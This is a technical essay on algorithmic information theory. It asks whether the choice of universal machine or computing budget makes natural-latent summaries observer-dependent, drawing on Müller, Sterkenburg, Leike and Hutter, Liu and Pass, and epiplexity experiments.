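The exceptions can be extreme. Müller takes an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses, then builds a second machine on which the one-bit program 0 prints s. Any program that starts with 1 runs the rest of its bits on the ordinary machine, so the second machine is also universal. The complexity of s falls from about 1,000,000 bits to 1, while the complexity of every other string rises by one bit. The second machine can simulate the ordinary one with a one-bit prefix, but an interpreter that runs the second machine's programs on the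 ordinary one has to contain s, so it is about a million bits long.

Müller is concerned with the complexity of single strings, but his machine gives an odd result for shared information. On it, s has a complexity of 1 bit, but the pair (s, s) still takes about a million bits, because a program that starts with 1 has no access to s. The mutual information of s with itself is then about −1,000,000 bits. This is consistent with the rule that mutual information is never negative by more than a constant, since the constant for this machine is about a million.

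A more useful library would let every program read s while it runs. The complexity of any string z on such a machine is K(z|s) on the ordinary machine, up to a small constant. The mutual information of x and y is therefore I(x:y|s). Choosing a machine with s in its library is the same as treating s as background knowledge that doesn't add to a program's length.

Suppose x and y are both equal to s, a string of n random bits. On the ordinary machine they share n bits, and s is their natural latent. On the library machine, a constant number of bits is enough to describe x, y or both together, so they share almost nothing and the empty string is a natural latent.

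Now let x and y be separate records of n coin tosses, and add to the library the string x⊕y, which marks where they differ. On the ordinary machine, the two records share no information. Given x⊕y, each record determines the other, so on the library machine they share n bits, and x is a natural latent over them.

This works for any pair of strings. If the library contains x, then x and y share no information, because describing x takes no bits. In general, a library removes the shared information when it mediates between x and y, so it amounts to a mediating summary built into the machine.

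The library has to be long to do this. By the chain rule,

|I(x:y|s) − I(x:y)| ≤ K(s), up to logarithmic slack,

so a library can change what x and y share by at most about its own length. To erase the 200,000 bits of the common block, it must contain at least 200,000 bits. They also have to be the right bits, and a library that someone filled before the coin tosses that produced x and y almost certainly doesn't help to describe either one.

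The order in which we choose the machines and the string therefore matters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the complexity per digit converges to the same value on both. But the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large if we fix the sequence first. This is awkward for a theory about a single history, because the history is one fixed string and we can't make the difference negligible by waiting for a longer one.

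### Turning program lengths into probabilities

Suppose we feed coin tosses to the reference machine in place of a program. A particular program p of |p| bits turns up with probability 2 to the power −|p|. The probability that the machine prints x is therefore

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program that prints x. The coding theorem states that

−log m(x) = K(x) + O(1),

where O(1) is an error no larger than some constant. So x has a probability of about 2 to the power −K(x), and this weighting of strings is the universal distribution. The probabilities add up to less than 1, because some inputs make the machine run for ever.

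One half of the theorem is immediate. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. For the other half, we show that if x has many long programs, it also has a short one. We run all programs in parallel and keep a running total, for each string, of the weights of the programs that have printed it. Whenever the total for x reaches a new, larger power of one half, 2^(−k), we give x a codeword of k + 1 bits. The weights of the codewords for x add up to at most m(x), and those for all strings add up to at most 1, so a self-delimiting code can include them all. The shortest codeword for x has at most log 1/m(x) + 2 bits. A decoder of fixed length can turn it back into x by repeating the procedure, so K(x) is at most log 1/m(x) plus a constant.

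The distribution is universal because it never assigns much less probability than any rival that a program can compute. For a computable distribution f, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the bound

m(x) ≥ f(x) · 2^(−K(f)−c).

The invariance theorem has the same form. If the interpreters are at most c bits long, the universal distributions of two machines differ by a factor of at most about 2^c on any string. The string s of a million coin tosses has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 on Müller's ordinary machine, but more than one half on the machine that prints s in response to the program 0.

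This looks like a difference between two priors, the probability distributions Bayesians start from before seeing any data. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that makes the comparison exact for machines that print an endless sequence bit by bit. We can define a universal distribution over sequences by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine of this kind. We can also define one by listing all the distributions that a program can approximate from below and taking their weighted average, with weights that a program can compute. Both methods produce the same set of universal distributions, so choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights, which are a prior.

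The theorem also holds if we replace the fair coin with one that lands heads nine times in ten. The set of distributions is the same, but programs of equal length can now have different probabilities. Sterkenburg therefore cautions against reading too much into the connection with simplicity. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which likely strings have short codewords, so "compressible" is relative to a code just as "probable" is relative to a distribution.

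Kolmogorov wrote that information theory "must precede probability theory". We can define program length with only a machine and a count of bits, and derive m from it afterwards. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* likewise describes complexity as "an objective attribute of the described object alone", although it also says that all senders and receivers assume the same universal description method in advance.

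Ray Solomonoff, who arrived at the same ideas independently, was mainly interested in the probabilities, because he wanted to predict sequences. His method predicts the next digit of a sequence by conditioning the universal distribution on the digits so far. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes this as completing the Bayesian framework, with all computable distributions as the hypotheses and a universal prior over them.

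The coding theorem can't settle whether choosing a universal machine means choosing a prior, because it lets us convert lengths into probabilities and back. The answer depends on how a particular argument uses these numbers. The agreement theorem for natural latents bounds the length of a program that turns one latent into another. Unlike some other arguments, it doesn't require us to consider any string likely or unlikely.

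### A distribution-free theorem that needs a prior

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) asks whether a device that controls its surroundings must contain information about them. The world W and the regulator R are programs that exchange messages for a fixed number of steps. They might represent a house and its thermostat. Let x be the record of the house's temperature with the thermostat connected, and y the record with it disconnected. The regulator is good if x is simpler than y, and Δ = K(y) − K(x) measures how good it is.

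The main theorem is

P(W,R|x) ≤ C · 2^(I(W:R)−Δ),

where P(W,R|x) is the probability, given the record x, that this particular house and thermostat produced it, and C is a constant. Suppose the temperature record takes 50,000 bits with the thermostat disconnected and 10,000 with it connected, so that Δ is 40,000. If a proposed house and thermostat share only 30,000 bits, the probability that they are the true explanation is at most C times 2 to the power −10,000. Good regulation is therefore supposed to be strong evidence that the regulator contains a model of the world.

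Ruffini calls the framework "distribution-free", which is accurate for Δ and I(W:R) because both are defined for individual strings. But the probability P depends on a prior, since the proof gives every program p a prior probability of 2^(−|p|). The proof then discards the programs that don't print x and divides by m(x). By the coding theorem, the pair W and R then has probability of about 2^(K(x)−K(W,R)). To complete the proof, K(W,R) is replaced with K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R), which equals it, and K(W) with its lower bound, K(y) minus a constant. This bound holds because the house can produce the record y without the thermostat.

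Very little of the theorem remains without the prior. The house W and thermostat R together produce x, so K(x) ≤ K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R) plus a constant. This gives an upper limit on the information they share, but the theorem was supposed to give a lower one. Suppose W is a machine that emits a million random bits unless someone presses its off switch, and R does nothing but press the switch. R then prevents all million bits from being emitted while sharing almost no information with W. The theorem allows this pair and only makes it extremely improbable, because a much shorter program could also have produced the silence, but anyone who can see the off switch has good reason to reject the prior behind that judgment.

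The choice of machine matters here too. If the library contains the record y from the disconnected thermostat, y can be described in very few bits. Unless y also helps to describe x, the gap falls from 40,000 bits to about −10,000, and the thermostat no longer counts as a good regulator. Ruffini notes that the constants depend on the universal machine, but a constant can be large enough to account for a change of this size.

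### Has the observer's choice moved into the machine?

A sceptic about natural abstraction without probabilities could argue as follows:

- Mediation and redundancy have no values until we choose a machine.
- Machines agree only up to a constant, and the constant can be as large as we like.
- Nothing in the world selects one machine.
- The things we want to summarise aren't always long compared with the constant.

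If all of this is true, the observer now chooses a machine instead of a distribution, and the summaries are no more objective than before.

The definitions require a universal machine, but the two agents in the agreement theorem can use different ones, as long as each machine can simulate the other with a short program. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and Lorell add the length of these programs to the error term ε.

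Suppose each inductor needs a 1,000-bit interpreter for the other's machine. Running the bartender's descriptions on the customer's machine requires adding an interpreter, which makes them 1,000 bits longer. The shortest descriptions on her machine may also be up to 1,000 bits shorter than those on his. His latent therefore meets each condition on her machine to within about 2,000 bits. If both latents were otherwise exact, she can compute hers from his with at most about 2,000 bits of additional information. He may need up to about 4,000 bits to compute his from hers, because errors in redundancy count twice. For a latent of 50,000 bits, the two agree on at least 92% of the content, apart from the usual slack.

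The constant can be as large as we like, but the guarantee weakens as it grows. With a moderate constant, the guarantee is still useful for long latents. If the bartender's machine has the whole 50,000-bit latent in its library, the interpreter must contain those 50,000 bits and the guarantee is vacuous. This is correct because his latent would be an empty string, and no short program could compute hers from it.

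The claim that nothing in the world selects a machine is harder to answer. Requiring a machine on which the laws of physics have a short program, as Ebtekar and Hutter assume in their work on thermodynamics, doesn't exclude library machines, because adding a library makes that program at most slightly longer. Also requiring the machine itself to be small rules out the extreme examples, since a Turing machine with a 590-bit table can't hold a million random bits. Two machines with tables of this size also have short interpreters for each other if both can run a short simulator for such tables. But the size requirement doesn't single out one machine, and it measures smallness by the length of a table in a particular format, which is another choice of description language.

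The requirement also conflicts with how Wentworth and Lorell use the machine. To make the types of drink separate, they give it access to a database of everything the two inductors already know. A person's background knowledge would be a very long library, so the machine that best suits the theory is far from the smallest one. Janzing and Schölkopf's default of conditioning on nothing is also less neutral than it seemed, because machines differ in what they have built in.

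The last claim, that real summaries can be short, seems right, and none of these replies answers it. Even on a single machine, the slack made a temperature given to three digits too short for the theorem. A 1,000-bit interpreter raises the threshold further, so a latent of a few hundred bits may also be too short. But even a 50-kilobyte compiler is negligible compared with the six billion bits of a human genome, if most of those bits can't be compressed away.

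### The search for a preferred machine

Müller's library machine seems plainly worse than the ordinary one, and he tried to formalize this impression with the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The library machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the library machine.

A machine that has read a few bits and is waiting for more behaves like a new machine. We can therefore take a random walk through the universal machines by feeding in coin tosses, one bit at a time. If only one of the two possible bits leaves us with a universal machine, we feed in that bit. Since an unnatural machine is hard to imitate, the walk should rarely reach it. If, in the long run, the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging over all machines with these weights would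 then give every string a probability, and hence a complexity, that didn't depend on which machine we chose.

Müller proves that the walk doesn't settle down by constructing a sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the sequence is one half at M₁, one quarter at M₂ and one eighth at M₃. It shrinks so quickly that a walk starting at M₁ has a probability of at least 0.288 of never leaving. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus because each one mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

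The walk does settle down on some smaller families of machines. In one family, every machine resets to the same universal machine when it reads a certain word. But someone has to choose the word and the universal machine, and Müller shows that this kind of arbitrariness is unavoidable. Any family on which the walk settles down can be turned into another by renaming the outputs, which means replacing each string the machines print with a different one. If a program can carry out and reverse the renaming, the new family works just as well as the old one, but the probabilities are attached to different strings.

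Müller interprets this physically. To measure the complexity of a gas, we have to write its state as a string, and we could list either the positions or the velocities first. Converting between the two formats is a renaming of this kind. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants from Kolmogorov complexity must fail because it will face the same ambiguity.

The conclusion is convincing about a unique machine, but the gas example makes the problem look milder than it is. Listing velocities before positions changes the complexity of every state by at most a small constant. Another permitted renaming swaps the string s of a million coin tosses with a string of a million zeros and changes nothing else. It changes the complexity of both strings by nearly a million bits, and has the same effect as putting s in the library. We would like to allow the first renaming and forbid the second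 for being so complicated, but measuring its complexity requires a machine, which is what the search was meant to find.

Sterkenburg is sceptical for a related reason. In Solomonoff's theory, the reason to use universal distributions is that they eventually learn any computable pattern. All of them do this equally well, so the theory provides no grounds for choosing one machine over another, and an argument for a "most natural" machine has to rest on something else. He thinks such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", that is, for particular assumptions about which patterns to expect.

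### Two machines compared with two Bayesians

Even if a machine amounts to a prior, that prior belongs to a restricted class. Ordinary Bayesians can disagree without limit. Suppose one is certain that a coin is fair, and another learns from the record that it lands heads 70% of the time. If we score each by adding up log 1/p, where p is the probability they gave to each result that occurred, the first loses about 119,000 more bits than the second in every million flips, and the gap keeps growing.

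This can't happen to two people who predict with universal distributions. Sterkenburg shows that, on every sequence, the total loss of such a predictor exceeds that of any other predictor in its pool by at most a constant. The pool includes the universal predictors defined by other universal machines. If the interpreters are 1,000 bits long, the difference in total loss never exceeds about 1,000 bits. Suppose one person gives 99% to what happens on a given day while the other gives 50%. The second person loses about 0.99 bits more that day, so this can happen only about 1,000 times unless the second person does better than the first on other days.

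Two people who choose different machines are therefore like two Bayesians who each give some weight to the other's whole way of predicting. Neither can treat a computable pattern as impossible. This is an advantage over an unrestricted choice of distribution, which would let someone put all their probability on the wrong history. The two may still disagree about the next digit. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

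The comparison also assumes that both people watch the same sequence. Agents who act can affect what they observe, and then even a small difference between priors may never disappear. Leike and Hutter show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They consider AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts with a universal mixture of possible environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Choose any computable policy, such as never entering a bar. Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves exactly as the original mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives it no reward ever again once it deviates. The new prior is

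ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ξ is the original mixture, ν is the added environment and ε is a small positive number.

The new prior ξ′, called a dogmatic prior, is still universal because it retains a share of the old one. But the agent now stays out of the bar unless it expects to do very badly by staying out. Staying out doesn't help it tell ν from ξ, since the two make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to sets of environments that don't include the mixture. It pairs each environment with a copy that punishes deviation from the policy, and gives the copy much more weight.

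The two priors are close by the standards of the invariance theorem. With ε at one in a thousand, ξ keeps a weight of one in 2,000 within ξ′, which corresponds to an interpreter of about 11 bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the forbidden action and the punishment, but it is also short if the policy is simple. A difference of this size would hardly affect a 50,000-bit latent that both agents extract from the same glasses. The difference matters because the agent with the dogmatic prior never goes in to see the glasses, and the agreement theorem applies only to agents who have the same data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can reduce the problem. For example, the agent can sample an environment from its current beliefs and act for a while as if it were the true one.

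For observers who only watch, supporters of Solomonoff's method can still reply that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts this for the ideal priors but points out that they can't be computed, and that the computable approximations people would have to use instead don't always converge.

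## Incomputability and observers with limited computation

No program can compute the universal distribution. By the coding theorem, such a program could also compute K(x) to within a constant, which is impossible.

The argument adapts the Richard–Berry paradox, which Grünwald and Vitányi explain with the phrase "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words". If such a number exists, the phrase describes it in thirteen. Suppose that a program of 100,000 bits computes K. We add a loop that goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first whose complexity is at least 1,000,000. The loop takes a few hundred bits and the number one million about 30, so the whole program is shorter than 101,000 bits. Yet it prints a string that no program shorter than 1,000,000 bits can print. The same contradiction arises if the program for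 K is longer, because we can raise the target from one million to any number m, and m takes only about log m + 2 log log m bits to write down.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives a stronger version. If a program outputs a value for the Kolmogorov complexity of infinitely many strings and outputs nothing for the rest, at least one of those values is wrong.

### Estimates from above and below

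We can still approach K(x) from above. We run all programs at most slightly longer than x, give them more and more steps, and keep the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate never rises and eventually equals K(x), but we can't tell when it has reached it, because a shorter program may still be running and there is no general method for deciding whether it will halt.

Lower bounds on K(x) are much harder to get than upper bounds. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) uses the Berry argument to show that, for any procedure that produces guaranteed lower bounds on K(x), there is a fixed number that the bounds never exceed, whatever the string. Similarly, for any sound formal system, there is a number L such that the system can't prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds L. On typical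 machines, L is often no more than a few thousand, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). So nobody can prove that our 200,000-bit block S is incompressible, and our only reason to believe it is that S came from coin tosses.

A natural latent depends on the mutual information I(x:y), which is the sum of the complexities of x and y minus the complexity of the pair. Our estimate of it falls when we find a shorter program for x or y alone, and rises when we find a shorter program for the pair. Two copies of the first million bits of π seem to share a million bits until we find the short program for π, and a string and its encrypted copy seem to share nothing until we find the cipher and the key.

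No procedure can approach I(x:y) from one side only. Lower bounds that kept improving toward I(x:y) would give such bounds for K too, because I(x:x) is about K(x), and we have just seen that K has no such bounds. Improving upper bounds are also impossible. Let a be an n-bit string, and let x⊕a be its bitwise XOR with a random n-bit string x. For most x, the strings x and x⊕a each take about n bits and the pair takes about n + K(a), so I(x:x⊕a) is n − K(a), up to logarithmic slack. Suppose we could compute improving upper bounds on I(x:x⊕a) for every x in parallel. Once the bounds had fallen to n − k for more than half of the strings x, we would know that K(a) was at least k, minus the slack. This would again give lower bounds on K that kept improving, which cannot exist.

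The published theorems are about a related quantity, the normalised information distance

max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The normalized information distance is about 0 for strings that short programs can convert into each other and about 1 for incompressible strings that have nothing in common. For our two million-bit strings with the common block, it is 0.8. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009), in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, prove that no estimate that only rises or only falls can approximate this distance to any reasonable precision. Bauwens and Blinnikov sharpen the result by proving that no such estimate can guarantee a smaller error than guessing one half for every pair, which is wrong by at most about one half. They also prove that any procedure that converges to the exact distance must switch between rising and falling many times on some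 pairs of strings. For strings of length up to n, the largest number of switches grows at least as fast as n/log n.

### Unknowable, but still a fact

The incomputability of K is a reason to doubt that we can know what the natural latents over strings are, but not to doubt that there is a fact about what they are. Once we have fixed the strings, the reference machine and the tolerance, each string has a shortest program, and a proposed latent either meets the conditions or doesn't. Similarly, any given program either halts or doesn't, although no general method can decide which.

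Vitányi cites a result, by Bauwens and others and then Teutsch, that a fast program can turn any string into a fairly short list guaranteed to contain one of its near-shortest descriptions. Only the choice from the list is uncomputable, so less knowledge is missing than it might seem. And if two observers reach different estimates of K(x), either both are too high or one is right, and their estimates converge with more searching. Two people with different probability distributions for a world that happens once may never have such a reason to agree.

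We can verify redundancy by finding a short program that computes z from x and another that computes z from y. To verify mediation, which means that x and y share nothing further once z is known, we would have to rule out every shorter joint description, and no general method can do that. An agent can therefore never have the same certainty that a summary is complete.

Incomputability is a more serious problem for the claim that real agents converge on the same summaries, because a fact that nobody can find can't explain what people do. The agreement theorem covers agents whose descriptions are within a few bits of the shortest. Suppose Alice notices that y contains an encrypted copy of S and Bob doesn't. His description of the pair is 200,000 bits too long, so the theorem allows their latents to differ by 200,000 bits, which is the whole latent. To apply the theorem to real agents, we would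 need evidence that they compress the world almost as well as possible, which requires lower bounds on K that we can't get. The theorem also guarantees only that a short program translates one latent into the other, and that program might run for longer than the age of the universe.

### What people use in place of K

The simplest substitute is an ordinary compressor. If C(x) is the length of the compressed file, we can replace the information distance with the normalised compression distance

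(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where xy is the two files joined together. Terwijn and colleagues call this measure parameter-free and list applications that range from genomics and music to hurricane forecasting. The compressor is itself a choice, though. The common program gzip looks for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 262,000 bits. In our example, the two copies of S are a million bits apart, so gzip finds no resemblance and gives a distance of about 1. A compressor with a longer memory would give 0.8.

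Vitányi acknowledges that this method assumes natural data contain no complicated mathematical constructs, such as the digits of π, and that a good compressor finds most of the regularities in the data. This seems reasonable for genomes and texts, but we can't check it, because we never know how much longer the compressed file is than the shortest program, whose length is K(x).

He is more critical of a popular method that runs many small Turing machines, counts how often each short string appears, and uses the coding theorem to convert the frequencies into complexities. These complexities are below about 20 bits, while the theorem's constant is probably much larger than 100.

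With the minimum description length principle, the choice is the class of models. The description length of x is the smallest value of

L(H) + log 1/P(x|H)

over all models H in the class, where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model. For the million digits of which 70% are 1s, a class with every possible bias gives about 881,000 bits and a class with only the fair coin gives 1,000,000. The irregular region of Rule 30 that had a program of about 100 bits would take about 500,000 under either class, because neither contains cellular automata. Vitányi cites a computable estimate of K whose chance of being wrong by more than k bits falls exponentially with k, provided that the data come from a source in a specified class. He adds that nobody has yet derived concrete classes from this analysis.

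Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program of any kind that prints x within t steps. We can compute it by trying programs in order of length and stopping each one after t steps. It depends on the time limit and the machine, and these choices interact because an interpreter for another machine adds steps as well as bits. Simulating the Rule 30 world directly for a million steps takes about a trillion cell updates. If the limit allows for this, the region's complexity is still about 100 bits. With a limit of ten million machine steps, no known program that prints the region in time is much shorter than a list of its cells.

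Even K^t is probably too hard to compute in practice. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse for almost all outputs, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when K^t is mildly hard on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least a modest fraction of strings. The theorem holds for any polynomial time limit at least slightly longer than the string's length. If our encryption is secure, then no feasible observer can compute K^t reliably.

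A time limit can also hide a natural latent completely. Terwijn and colleagues show that for any sufficiently large computable time limit, there are incompressible n-bit strings x and y with this property. Short programs can convert each string into the other if given enough time, but within the limit, at least one string takes about n bits to describe from the other. The construction uses a string a that a short program can produce, but not within the limit, and sets y to x⊕a. Without the limit, x and y share all their information, and x is their natural latent. The result requires no cryptographic assumptions.

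### When one string helps more than the other

With a deadline, the symmetry of information can fail, so that x helps to describe y much more than y helps to describe x.

Let f be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that maps each n-bit input to a different n-bit output. Choose a random x of 1,000 bits and let y be f(x). A short, fast program turns x into y, so knowing x shortens the description of y by about 1,000 bits. Without a time limit, knowing y shortens the description of x by just as much, because a short program can try all 2^1000 inputs until one gives y. But suppose that no method of reversing f beats trial and error, and the time limit allows 2^80 trials. The shortest program that finishes in time can then contain 920 bits of x and search for the other 80, so knowing y shortens the description of x by only about 80 bits.

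The asymmetry doesn't require such an ideal function. If some d-bit program turned y into x within the time limit, we could reverse f with probability at least 2^(−d) by guessing the program at random. When d is a fixed multiple of log n, that probability is only polynomially small, which is too high for a one-way function. So for most x, once n is large enough, the shortest program that turns y into x within the time limit must be longer than any fixed multiple of log n. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) uses this idea to show that if symmetry of information held on average for a randomised version of K^t, one-way functions would not exist.

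*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits the original result, that one-way functions break the symmetry, to Longpré's papers with Watanabe and with Mocas in the early 1990s. In 2023, Hirahara, Ilango, Lu, Nanashima and Oliveira proved that, for a probabilistic version of time-bounded complexity, one-way functions exist if and only if the symmetry fails on average.

The proof of the agreement theorem uses the symmetry each time it starts a chain from a different string, so the proof fails for agents with limited time. If one-way permutations exist, the theorem itself is false for such agents. Let f be a one-way permutation and r a random string of 50,000 bits, and suppose that every glass in the bar consists of f(r) followed by a million bits of its own noise. The bartender uses f(r) as his latent. The customer designed the glasses, so she knows r, and her latent is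 r with an instruction to apply f. Each latent, together with the noise, describes every glass quickly and without wasting bits, both alone and as part of the collection. So each is a natural latent by Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, even with a time limit. She can quickly compute his latent from hers, but he can't compute hers from his in the time he has.

The customer's latent is unusual because nobody could have obtained it by looking at the glasses. If we strengthen redundancy to require a short and *fast* program that recovers the latent from any one glass, her latent no longer qualifies. When a customer's latent does qualify, the bartender can translate without using the symmetry. He pours a fresh drink from his own latent and runs the customer's recovery program on it. This should work because the program recovers the same latent from x₁ and x₂, whose noise strings are unrelated.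 The latent therefore can't depend on either one's noise, and the program should also recover it from a drink with new noise. The translation takes only as long as pouring the drink and running the program.

This is a sketch, not a theorem, and it relies on the fresh noise being typical, which we can guarantee only by drawing it at random. But it suggests that agents with limited computation can agree about summaries that both can extract. In her review of the string version, Kosoy mentioned that she had recently invented efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity, which she described as unpublished work, and wondered whether natural latents would carry over to them.

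### Structure for an observer with a deadline

Finzi and colleagues approach limited computation from machine learning. They start with three statements that are correct in both Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov's but seem to conflict with experience:

- **Deterministic computation can't create information.** Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from simple rules and a simple algorithm and ended with megabytes of useful weights.
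- **The order of the data doesn't matter.** Yet language models predict English text better from left to right than in reverse.
- **A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that generated them.** Yet to predict a cellular automaton without simulating it, an observer has to learn about moving patterns that its rule doesn't mention.

They argue that all three conflicts come from assuming an observer with unlimited computation.

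Their alternative divides the information in data X into structure and noise. Consider all programs P that can both sample from a probability distribution and compute its probabilities within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over X. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of X, and the remaining term is its time-bounded entropy. For the 30,000 outputs that each revealed one row of a random table, the table counts as structure, because including it in P saves more bits than it takes, and the choice of rows and the other digits count as noise.

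Pseudorandom generators show how this differs from K^t. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's K^t is about the length of the seed, because the generator is a short, fast program. But an observer without the seed can't predict the string. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, while its epiplexity is close to a constant. They also prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows without limit, although the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic.

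They estimate these quantities by training neural networks. In the simpler method, they record the network's loss on each new piece of data, which is the number of bits needed to encode it, and add up how far each loss exceeds the final loss. This total approximates how much the network has learned. The method isn't rigorous, partly because it relies on the symmetry of information, which doesn't extend to programs with a time limit. In a slower method, they train a second network on samples from the first, which yields an explicit code for the trained second network. The simpler method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

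In one experiment, networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of an automaton. For Rule 15, which is periodic, they learned quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were small. For Rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was almost zero. For Rule 54, which produces interacting patterns, they kept improving as computation increased, and epiplexity was high. Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes the three rules, because each takes eight bits to specify.

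In a second experiment, the network had to predict the row after four steps of Rule 30 with h of the 32 input cells hidden. The loss levelled off at the expected h bits, but the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. We would expect this if the network had in effect learned to try all 2^h possibilities, a procedure that is not part of the rule that generated the data.

Finzi and colleagues studied the effect of order by training networks on the same chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and gave them a higher epiplexity. Networks trained on the position-first version were about as accurate on chess puzzles as the other networks and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The difference disappeared when little computation was available.

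The experiments on natural data used networks of up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was noise. Extrapolating to a trillion tokens (the small units into which the data are divided) and 10^25 operations again put text first and images last.

This theory provides much of what natural abstraction needs, but it brings back a probability distribution, because X is a random variable rather than a single string. Finzi and colleagues explain why a version for single strings fails. If we split a string's shortest fast description into a model and remaining data, the model can always be a general interpreter with a timer, and everything specific to the string can go into the data. Every string then has the same small amount of structure. We got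 a similar result for single objects when we allowed all programs as models, and we fixed it by comparing several objects. No one seems to have tried this for epiplexity.

### Short descriptions that training doesn't find

An agent has to find a program as well as run it before a deadline. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, study this for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They define a family of training objectives that measure the combined description length of the network and the data. As the network's resources increase, the best solution under such an objective compresses any dataset as well as the shortest program does, up to a constant. They prove that these objectives exist for transformers and construct one that standard training methods can work with.

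On an algorithmic task, their objective gave the best score to a simple solution that also worked well on new cases, but standard optimisers that started from random weights didn't find it. For natural abstraction, this means that two networks with the same data and the same objective could have the same ideal summary and both fail to learn it. If they learn similar summaries anyway, the way training searches for solutions must be part of the explanation. The negative result comes from one task, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

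### A limit that everyone shares

Every substitute for K adds a choice, but a defender of natural abstraction can reply that nobody chooses a limit that all feasible observers share. For example, no one can reverse a secure one-way function or simulate the history of the universe from its first moment. Finzi and colleagues accept that much simpler programs for natural data might exist, perhaps ones that simulate basic physics, but expect them to be "inaccessible to any physically realizable observer".

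If the world is deterministic and has a short description, a short program could generate each of two human genomes, so the genomes share very little algorithmic information. Limiting the observer's computation answers this problem, because no feasible observer could run that program. To any such observer, the genomes would be long strings that match almost everywhere, and the common part would be worth storing once.

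The reply works less well for the exact time limit. Real observers have far less computation than any physical limit allows, and the amount varies by many orders of magnitude. When Finzi and colleagues gave networks more computation to predict Rule 54, the epiplexity first rose, as the networks apparently learned more of the moving patterns and their collisions. Past a certain amount of computation, a network that could apply the rule step by step did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Observers on either side of that threshold would keep different summaries of the same world. Most of the theorems use polynomial time as the limit, but this doesn't determine which summary an observer keeps, because it describes how running time grows with input length and sets no deadline for a single history.

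Observers with equal computation budgets can also differ in what they know. Someone who knows the seed of a pseudorandom generator has a short description of its output, which looks like noise to everyone else.

Still, we can measure an observer's computing budget, unlike a choice of prior. We can also ask how much the budget can change before the summary does. For a litre of air, the range seems to be enormous, because neither a person with a notebook nor the largest computer can follow 10²² molecules, and both can use temperature and pressure. Finzi and colleagues calculate that if current scaling trends hold, the epiplexity of a fixed dataset levels off as computation increases. But two networks can learn equal amounts of different structure, so this calculation doesn't show whether their summaries agree.
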